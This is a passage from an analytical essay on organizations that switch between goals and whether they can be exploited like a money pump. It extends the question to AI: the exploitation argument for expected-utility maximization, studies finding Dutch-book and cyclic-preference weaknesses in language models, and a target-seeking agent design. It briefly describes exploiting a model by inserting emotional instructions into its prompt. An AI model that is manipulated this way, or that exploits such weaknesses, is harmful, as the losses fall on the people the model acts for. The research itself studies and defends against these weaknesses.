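If carmakers followed the strict switching rule and put efficiency first, a car short on efficiency would improve by the same amount whether or not it was also short on safety. In the table, it improves more if it is short on both. Under the same rule, a car that had met its efficiency target would lose more efficiency if it was short on safety, because its makers would have stopped pursuing efficiency and turned to safety. In the table, this holds for cars exactly on target but not for cars a full point above it.

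Hu tested twelve such combinations, covering each pair of goals in both directions, above and below target. In eight of them, falling short of the second goal made no clear difference, so carmakers seem to have treated the three goals mostly separately. In the other four, the effect varied with the pair of goals and with whether the car had met the first one.

Hu concludes that attention is "not a question of all or nothing". Carmakers always give each goal some minimum attention and shift only the rest, because they have to meet government standards for safety and fuel economy, some of their engineers are too specialized to move, and no group within the firm will let the others ignore its goal entirely. During Toyota's safety recall in 2010, a manager told *Automotive News* that the company was moving engineers to safety, which might slow down new products, but was trying to keep those products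 on schedule. An agent that followed the strict switching rule would not have tried to keep the schedule while safety was below target.

Car ratings, however, are only indirect evidence of attention. A car keeps its airbags when the engineers turn to fuel economy, so its safety rating could stay the same for years after they stopped working on safety. Ratings also vary by chance, and a better rating tends to follow an unusually bad one even if nobody is trying to meet a target.

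Hu also estimated how the three ratings influence one another over time. If a car's efficiency rose by one standard deviation, its safety would be about a third of a standard deviation lower the next year, but a rise in safety had no clear effect on efficiency. The fee pump requires sacrifices in both directions, but Hu's estimates show a clear loss only in safety.

All of this depends on what the targets were. Hu repeated the analysis assuming that carmakers with above-average cars aim for the 75th percentile instead of the average. This reduced the sample from almost 900 observations to about 250, and cars that were short on efficiency or reliability now seemed to improve less than others instead of more. Hu found this puzzling. A trader would also have to guess a firm's targets, unless they were a supplier or consultant who had seen them.

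Such a trader would also have to study each firm separately. Car models' ratings changed in very different ways, even when the models were equally far from the same targets.

### Airlines after a crash

Airlines can make their fleets safer by replacing aircraft, but this is expensive because they may have to sell the old ones at a discount and buy the new ones at a premium. INSEAD Knowledge's *How Airlines Manage Conflicts Between Profits and Safety* describes a study of what airlines did after accidents that left an aircraft permanently unfit to fly. Airlines with low profits were more inclined to sell aircraft, even though profitable airlines could presumably better afford to replace them. Among airlines with above-average safety records, those with low profits increased their aircraft sales by 55 percent, and those with high profits by only 29 percent. Among airlines with below-average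 records, those with low profits were 50 percent more likely to sell than those with higher profits.

Greve found the reverse among insurers, which paid more attention to their second goal when their profits were good. The airline researchers explain that managers respond more strongly to the goal they consider more important for the firm's survival. A struggling airline might not survive the scandal of another crash, while a prosperous one probably would.

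The airlines in the study put neither safety nor profits strictly first. An airline that put safety strictly first would react to a crash in the same way whatever its profits, and one that put profits strictly first wouldn't spend money on safer aircraft while its profits were low. A trader who had learned from the insurers that firms put profit first would have misjudged the airlines.

Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University found a different pattern in the accident records of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007. According to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates*, an accident became 7 percent less likely for every 10 percent by which an airline's financial results differed from its profit goal. Accidents were most common at airlines just hitting their profit targets and less common at those well above or below them, according to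 Dawn's *Less safety conscious firms* (2015). Madsen thinks managers may unknowingly pay less attention to safety when they are close to a profit target.

The strict switching rule doesn't predict this, because an agent that follows it neglects parts completely whether it is one unit short of fuel or nine. If Madsen is right, firms are most willing to sacrifice one goal when a small sacrifice might be enough to reach another. That would help a trader running the fee pump, who always keeps the agent one unit short.

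But Madsen had to infer the neglect from the accidents. INSEAD Knowledge also mentions good evidence that an airline's safety record gets worse when its profits are low, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that airlines far below their profit targets have fewer accidents.

Managers may also ignore a shortfall. Hu describes an experiment and a field study by Audia and Brion (2007) in which managers who were doing badly on their main goal but well on a secondary one shifted their attention to the secondary one. This let them feel better about their performance. A manager like this is hard to pump because he doesn't want to buy what he is short of, but his firm may keep missing its main target.

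### Who might profit from a missed target

When an unprofitable airline replaces its aircraft after a crash, others profit by buying the old ones at a discount or selling it new ones at a premium. But the airline gets something for its money, a different fleet that it presumably considers safer. It would be more like the fuel-and-parts agent if it later went back to the old model, again at a loss, even though the model had not changed.

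Managers can also profit from their own firm's target. According to *Strategic Upward Striving Toward $100 Million Revenue*, firms grow faster as their annual revenue approaches $100 million. When they reach it, executive pay, press coverage and investment by new institutions all jump. Executives at a firm with $95 million in revenue therefore have a reason to chase the last $5 million even if it isn't worth the cost. Yet the study found no sign that these firms became less profitable or invested less efficiently, so the managers' gains don't seem to have come at the firm's expense. Perhaps this is because managers tend to set goals they can comfortably reach.

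Acquisitions may also offer evidence of money pumps, since a firm short of its growth target may be willing to overpay for another company. Behavioral Strategy Wiki's reading list *Capacity Expansion × Aspiration Adjustment* includes an article by Kim, Haleblian and Finkelstein (2011) on the premiums paid by firms "desperate to grow via acquisition". A high premium would show that sellers can profit when a buyer neglects its other goals. To show that a firm lost money by switching goals, we would also have to know what it did with the company afterward.

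Suppose an insurer is below its target size and pays $120 million for a rival worth $100 million. The cost of running the rival then pushes the insurer's profits below target, so it sells the rival for $90 million. The insurer is back to its original size and has lost $30 million. The seller and the later buyer don't need to know each other or the insurer's targets, only that it is eager to buy or eager to sell.

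None of the studies above contains a clean example of a pumped firm. They mostly measure how much a firm grows, how its products change or how many aircraft it sells, and a firm could do any of these things without ever buying back what it had given up.

### Reversals that nobody planned

A firm can also go back and forth between goals without anyone leading it. Liu, Mahmoud and colleagues, in *Oscillations in Organizational Attention*, simulated an organization with two goals that moves resources toward whichever is further below target. The organization starts with 120 units of resources for one goal and 80 for the other, and resources take time to affect performance. It keeps moving resources back and forth if work on each goal harms the other, but settles down if work on each helps the other.

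The simulated organization gives more resources to the goal with the larger shortfall, but always gives the other a share. So an organization can go back and forth between goals under a less extreme rule than strict switching. Whether it loses much by doing so depends on the cost of moving resources. A simulation also can't show how often real firms have goals that harm each other this badly.

Cutting a department and then rebuilding it is likely to be an expensive reversal. A manufacturer that misses its profit target might dismiss 20 maintenance engineers and pay each $10,000 in severance. If its profits recover a year later but its machines keep breaking down, it might spend $15,000 to recruit each of 20 new engineers. It would then have spent $500,000 to get back to a team of the same size. It would also have saved a year's wages and gone without a year's maintenance, so its real loss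 could be larger or smaller.

Even if the loss is large, switching between goals may not be the cause. If orders collapsed and then came back, a firm that had weighed profits against maintenance throughout might have made the same decisions. It might regret them, but only because it couldn't have known that orders would recover so soon.

The car industry went through a swing of this kind. In 1981, average fuel economy rose sharply while safety fell. After 1996, fuel economy was mostly below its average for the whole period, and safety was mostly above. Hu attributes the 1981 jump mainly to federal fuel economy rules and the rise in oil prices in the late 1970s, and connects the later decline in fuel economy with the arrival of compact pickups and more SUVs. The swing therefore doesn't by itself show that carmakers gave up safety for efficiency and then changed their minds.

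Aircraft orders can mislead in the same way. In 2019, after two fatal crashes, several airlines were reportedly dropping or reviewing their orders for the Boeing 737 Max. If one of them cancelled its order and placed it again once Boeing had fixed the aircraft, it would have been ordering a different product under the same name.

One way to separate the two explanations is to compare firms that face the same conditions but are short of different targets. Oil prices should lead most carmakers to make a change at about the same time, whereas goal switching should lead a carmaker that has just missed its efficiency target to make the change when its rivals don't. Hu's estimates allow for differences between years, which removes the effect of anything that influenced all the cars equally. But they can't rule out events that affected only one firm, such as a recall or the loss of a factory.

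### What keeps the losses down

Spare resources protect a firm by making shortfalls less frequent and giving it more choice about how to respond to them. *Structuring the situation* cites research showing that firms with small financial reserves react to low profits by conserving resources, while firms with large reserves do not. A firm with large reserves can, for example, keep its maintenance team when profits are low instead of cutting it and having to rebuild it later.

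Hu's results complicate this. For cars with high sales, carmakers sometimes responded differently to one goal when a second was below target. Hu found no such effects for cars with low sales, and found a similar difference between older and newer models. Hu argues that these differences arise because moving attention from one goal to another is risky, and only cars with plenty of resources behind them can absorb the risk. If so, spare resources make each switch less harmful but may also lead to more switches.

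Rules that set a minimum for each goal offer more direct protection. Government standards prevent a carmaker from letting safety fall below a certain level, even when it is far short of its other targets. Within a firm, a budget reserved for maintenance does much the same. Both work like the constraint rule. Long contracts can also discourage a firm from changing course, but a firm that changes anyway pays more if there is a cancellation fee.

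Protecting every goal at once can leave a firm unable to improve. *Hoping for A to Z While Rewarding Only A* (Ethiraj and Levinthal, 2009) reports computer simulations of organizations with many goals. Even a simple organization stopped improving when it was judged by many weakly related measures, because its members couldn't find changes that improved all of them. According to Hu's summary, it did better if it ignored some of its goals, gave different goals to different people, or pursued them at different times. Attending to goals in turn therefore has a benefit, which an owner would have to weigh against the risk of paying for reversals.

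Ordinary procedures also slow a firm down. When profits fall short, the chief executive or top managers usually start the search for a remedy, other people work out the details, and top managers or the board approve the result. Someone in this chain may notice that the firm is about to buy back what it sold last year. This works like the memory rule, provided that the people who remember the sale still work there and can influence the decision.

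Separate departments make it harder to sacrifice one goal for another, since a buyer who is short of fuel can't give away parts that belong to someone else. *When Firms Pursue Multiple Goals, Organization Design Is Crucial*, from the McCombs School of Business, describes research suggesting that they also spare people from pursuing several targets at once, which splits their effort and hurts their performance. Hu cites a 1980 study in which Burton and Obel found that organizations with self-contained divisions outperformed those with a department for each function, especially when their activities had little effect on one another.

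When activities do affect one another, departments can undo each other's work. INSEAD Knowledge suggests that an airline's senior managers may replace aircraft if they suspect that cost-cutting elsewhere in the company is endangering safety. One part of the airline would then be spending money to restore the safety that another had given up to save money. Each side would have done what it thought best, as the married couple did when they paid three fees to keep what they had. But if the new aircraft cost more than the cuts had saved, the airline could end up no safer and with less money.

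### How to find a pumped firm

The aircraft ownership records that the airline researchers used would be a good place to start. An analyst could look for airlines that sold a model and bought it again a few years later. She would need the prices, to see whether the airline lost money, and its internal targets at both dates, to see whether it was missing its profit target when it sold and its safety or capacity target when it bought. She would also need to know whether other airlines did the same at the time, since a general change in fuel prices or demand could explain both decisions.

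To show that somebody had exploited the airline, she would need to know what the dealer knew. His quotes to several airlines for the same aircraft in the same month would help. If he asked more from airlines that were below a target, he might have been exploiting the shortfall, but he might also have charged struggling airlines more because he was less sure they would pay.

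## Language models and the exploitation argument about AI

Firms can survive for decades with conflicting goals, but according to one argument, highly capable AI systems will come to behave as if they maximize expected utility, because others could exploit them if they didn't. Steve Omohundro published an early version of this argument in 2008, and Yudkowsky later developed it. If it is right, an AI system that pursues whichever goal is below target will either change or lose out to systems that don't choose goals this way.

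An agent maximizes expected utility if it gives every possible outcome a number, weights the numbers by how likely the outcomes are, and picks the option with the highest total. Any agent whose preferences satisfy four conditions, the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, will act as if it does this:

- Completeness: it can compare any two options.
- Transitivity: it has no cyclic preferences like Mr. S.'s.
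- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a chance of A to the same chance of B, when it would otherwise get the same third thing.
- Continuity: if it ranks A above B and B above C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when A is likely enough, but not when C is likely enough.

*There are no coherence theorems* points out that exploitation doesn't appear in the theorem that connects these conditions to expected utility, so that part of the argument has to come from money pumps.

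### Bales's reply

In *Will AI avoid exploitation?*, the philosopher Adam Bales responds to the exploitation argument. As Riley Harris summarizes it, the argument depends on three claims: that AI will avoid exploitation, that avoiding exploitation means maximizing expected utility, and that we can predict what expected utility maximizers will do. Bales argues that all three are false.

Philosophers have built money pumps against agents that violate completeness, transitivity or independence, but not against those that violate only continuity. The closest case is someone who pays a fixed sum to remove a chance of death, however tiny. Bales doubts that a capable AI would have to avoid behaving this way. He imagines one that counts suffering in proportion to the number of people who suffer, and so treats the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad. It might pay a fixed sum to make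 such suffering slightly less likely. But it wouldn't necessarily give £100 to a stranger who promised infinite value in return, because it would also have to consider that he might be lying and that it could put the money to better use.

Two of the invented fuel-and-parts agents also count against the claim that avoiding exploitation means maximizing expected utility. One gives fuel absolute priority over parts, even when it has to gamble. This violates continuity, but nobody can lead the agent through a cycle of trades if it measures exactly. The other follows the constraint rule and is also safe from the fee pump, although no single ranking explains its choices.

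The case for expecting AI to avoid exploitation is that developers will work hard to make their systems capable and will keep the ones that perform best. This will tend to remove weaknesses that hurt a system's performance, but it will do much less to remove those that no trader ever finds.

Even if an AI maximizes expected utility, that may tell us little about what it will do. If utility can depend on the whole history of trades, we can write a utility function for the agent in the fee pump that gives the highest value to whatever its switching rule makes it do. The agent would then maximize utility while losing all its money. Bales suggests that working out what goals, if any, an AI is likely to develop may sometimes matter more than finding the right formal model of it.

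### A patch or a utility function

Suppose a company finds that its buying agent has paid 100 in fees to go back and forth between X (9, 11) and Y (11, 9). The easiest repair is to stop the agent from reversing any trade within a week. This slows the fee pump, but a trader can still collect a fee every week. The company could instead have the agent remember its past holdings, which would work until a trader got around it with small bribes. Or it could adopt the constraint rule, which stops the fee pump permanently without requiring anyone to decide how much fuel a spare part is worth.

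How far the company goes in fixing the agent depends on how persistent its traders are. If they know only one trick, a patch against that trick is enough. If they will try every possible circle of trades, the agent needs a rule that never leads it back to the holdings it started with. When the number of possible holdings is finite, any such rule has a matching score that rises with every trade the agent accepts. This is still much less than expected utility requires, because the agent doesn't have to choose the trade that raises the score most, and the score needn't account for risk.

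### Bets against language models

Researchers can't yet test the highly capable systems that the argument is about, but they can test language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. According to Andrews's *Revealed Rationality* (2026), Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper found in 2025 that language models give inconsistent probabilities and have cyclic preferences. A trader can exploit inconsistent probabilities with Dutch books, sets of bets on which the model loses whatever happens, and cyclic preferences with money pumps. The three researchers also proposed correcting the models' answers afterwards.

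Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured how much a bettor could win from 15 models. They showed each model 60 days of a stock's returns and asked it 14 questions, each in a separate session, about how likely the next day's return was to fall in various ranges. They repeated this for 100 combinations of stock and date, then calculated the largest profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against the answers.

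In one case, a model assigned a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, measured in standard deviations, and 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1. These add up to 0.7833, but it assigned 0.8167 to a return between −1 and 1. Someone could bet a third of a unit on each of the narrow ranges and a third of a unit against the wide one. The payouts would cancel, and the bettor would keep a third of the difference, or about 0.011 units.

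The average guaranteed profit ranged from about 0.2 cents per dollar staked, for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, to about 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. More consistent models also tended to be more accurate, although the models differed much less in accuracy than in consistency. These profits are hypothetical, since nobody could bet against the models.

In further experiments, Andrews and Sarkar found that GPT-OSS-120B became less consistent when they added irrelevant remarks to the question, such as that the person asking had drunk coffee that morning or had a phone battery at 70 percent. When they asked all 14 questions at once, the inconsistency almost disappeared. Asking the same question several times and averaging the answers helped only a little, because 95 percent of the answers were the same every time.

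The fuel-and-parts agent also chooses more sensibly when it sees both trades together, since it refuses a round trip offered as a single deal but accepts the two halves separately. The causes differ, because the agent changes its goal between trades, while the model answers each question without seeing the others.

### Cycles in what models choose

*Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) tested ten versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, which are now old models. The models chose between pairs of gambles that psychologists had used to look for cyclic preferences in people. One set ran in small steps from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00. Someone who ignores small differences in probability would choose the bigger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles, but might choose the better chance when comparing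 the first and last. The fuel-and-parts agent made the same mistake when its gauge couldn't detect a difference of one unit.

The models made 60,000 choices, each with no memory of the others. Of 600 statistical tests, only 11 gave substantial evidence against transitivity. All 11 involved models that Meta had trained further for conversation or following instructions, and 7 involved Llama 3 8B Instruct.

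One of the two versions of transitivity tested allows the model to use a different ranking for each answer, as long as it picks the ranking at random and each ranking is transitive. An agent that ranked by fuel on a random half of the questions and by parts on the other half would pass, so passing doesn't rule out switching between goals.

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested all four axioms and found that models of different families and sizes satisfied them more often when they reasoned at length before answering. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) similarly found that conversational models, but not reasoning models, are sensitive to the order of the options and to whether the question describes them as gains or losses.

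Reasoning was less helpful when Tak and colleagues told a model what to feel. Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, almost never gambled when told to be afraid. When told to be angry, it gambled more, even when the safe amount was worth more than the gamble. In principle, a trader who could write part of the model's instructions could exploit this. He might tell it to be afraid and buy a gamble from it for $5, then tell it to be angry and sell the same gamble back for $12. These prices are invented, and the experiment tested single choices rather than trades. As in the fee pump, the trader would control which ranking was active.

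The wording of a question can affect a model's choices even when it doesn't mention emotion. According to *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one*, models show the same kind of reversal that Lichtenstein and Slovic found in people. The post advises developers who use models both to choose and to set prices to test the two together, and not to rely on the highest reasoning settings alone. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) also finds that models' preferences change with how the options are presented. It points out that if a model's choices form a cycle, any money a trader takes comes from the person the model is acting for.

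### Happiness and the alligator

*Utility Engineering* (2025) reports that larger models have fewer cycles in their preferences. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, of the Machine Intelligence and Normative Theory Lab (MINT), disputed this with a harder test in *Incoherent Values?* (2026). They took 100 outcomes, such as a person being happy for ten minutes, and wrote three worse and three better versions of each. They then had models choose between each version and each of 30 unrelated outcomes, 20 times per pair.

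A model with consistent values should never choose a better version of an option less often than a worse one when the alternative stays the same. In an example from MINT's *Incoherent Values?*, a slideshow about the study, the alternative is saving one alligator. The other option involves a person's happiness, and as that happiness increased, GLM-4.5 Hybrid twice became less likely to choose this option over the alligator.

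On average, the models passed this test for 59.5 percent of the comparisons, although they correctly ranked the seven versions against one another 97.3 percent of the time. The table shows how often six models passed with and without reasoning.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
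| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning helped five of the six models. Size mattered less than *Utility Engineering* suggests, since GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full-size GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues warn that this result is hard to interpret, because developers often train small models to imitate larger ones.

The 40 percent of comparisons that failed aren't all money pumps. A model that chooses mild happiness over the alligator 90 percent of the time and ordinary happiness over it 85 percent of the time fails, but it still usually prefers both to the alligator. To form a cycle, it would have to usually choose mild happiness over the alligator and the alligator over ordinary happiness. Ajayi and colleagues say that in most comparisons models choose the same option nearly every time, so some of the failures probably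 do form cycles, but the pass rate doesn't show how many.

*LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* makes the stronger claim that cycles are unavoidable in any system that works by predicting the next word. It argues that picking the most likely description of an action isn't the same as picking the action with the highest expected value. It suggests that people could use this weakness to control AI systems. But if people can control a system by taking its money, criminals can also steal from it. Even if the weakness is unavoidable, it may be too small for a trader to profit from.

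### Training models to be consistent

Andrews proposes using such tests to score and train models. A developer would generate many choice problems, record the model's answers, and calculate a penalty for inconsistency. Nobody would have to decide which answers were right, because the test only compares the model's answers with one another.

One of his three tests uses the guaranteed profit from a Dutch book. Another has the model spend different budgets at different prices and measures how far the budgets would have to shrink before its choices stopped contradicting one another. He considers using the money pump index for this test, but notes that the index is inconvenient for training because it can jump when a choice changes only slightly. The third test checks whether a single set of beliefs and a single utility function can explain how the model invests under uncertainty.

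Andrews warns that passing all these tests wouldn't make a model good, since its beliefs and goals could be consistent but terrible. He and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150 percent is perfectly consistent.

A model could also pass the budget test and still be vulnerable to the fee pump. Suppose the fuel-and-parts agent has 9 units of fuel and 11 of parts in every question. It would spend every budget on fuel, so its choices would be consistent. To detect the vulnerability, the developer would have to include questions in which the agent was short of parts and compare its answers in both situations.

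*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) proposes training a model against a smaller network, the trader, that learns to find bets with a guaranteed profit. The model learns to do its task while leaving the trader as little profit as possible. This should protect the model better than a patch against one known trick, because the trader keeps searching for new ones. The proposal uses a separate, fixed check to approve the finished model's answers, which seems wise because the model might learn to beat only the trader it trained with.

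No study appears to have tested whether a language model switches goals when one reaches its target. The studies above look for inconsistency in general, and none gave a model two targets and let it keep what it bought. A direct test would tell the model its stocks and targets, offer it two-for-two swaps in both directions, and update its stocks after each trade. The instructions shouldn't tell the model which goal to pursue first, or the test would mostly measure how well the model follows instructions.

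### Agents that carry their targets forward

Some AI researchers want to build agents that aim for a target because they think an agent that maximizes anything could be dangerous. A series of posts on the forum LessWrong describes one such design. In its simplest version, the agent must make the expected total of some quantity equal a given number. For each action, it calculates the lowest and highest totals it could expect afterward, and sets a target for that action as close to the overall target as this range allows. It then chooses at random between one action whose target is at or below the overall target and another whose target is at or above it, with odds that make the average target equal the overall one.

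In the posts' example, a household robot has to bring home 2.5 apples on average. It can stay at home and get none, or walk to the market, which sells packs of three, and buy one or two packs. Choosing between these two actions, it walks with a probability of 5/6 and buys one pack. It could also take public transport, which gets it to the market in time with a probability of 2/3. Its expected total would then be between 2 and 4 apples, and 2.5 is a quarter of the way up that range. If it arrives in time, it sets its new target a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, at 3.75 apples. Since 2/3 of 3.75 is 2.5, it still meets its original target on average. The posts prove that the agent always meets its target on average if the target is possible and the agent correctly predicts the effects of its actions.

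This agent has only one goal, so it doesn't switch goals during a task, but it can still waste money. Suppose it holds X, has a target of 10 units of fuel, and knows that a trader will make 100 offers to swap X and Y for a fee of 1. Until the last offer, it can still finish with either 9 or 11 units whether it accepts or refuses, so both choices are equally good ways to reach its target. The design lets it choose between the two arbitrarily, so it could accept the first 99 offers, then toss a coin to decide on the last.

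The posts also mention versions with several targets, such as at least two apples and one pear at no more than €1 per item. With targets for fuel and parts and a limit on fees, the agent could refuse the first 99 offers and toss a coin only at the end. It would finish with an average of 10 units of each good and pay an average fee of 0.50, but it would always be one unit short of fuel or parts.

The agent can start switching again when it gets a new task. Under the design, it receives its tasks one at a time and doesn't know what they will be. Suppose its task on Monday is to gain 2 units of fuel, and the trader charges it 1 to swap X for Y. On Tuesday its task is to gain 2 units of parts, and it pays another 1 to swap back. It has met both targets exactly, but it is back at X with 2 less money because Tuesday's task didn't require it to keep Monday's fuel.
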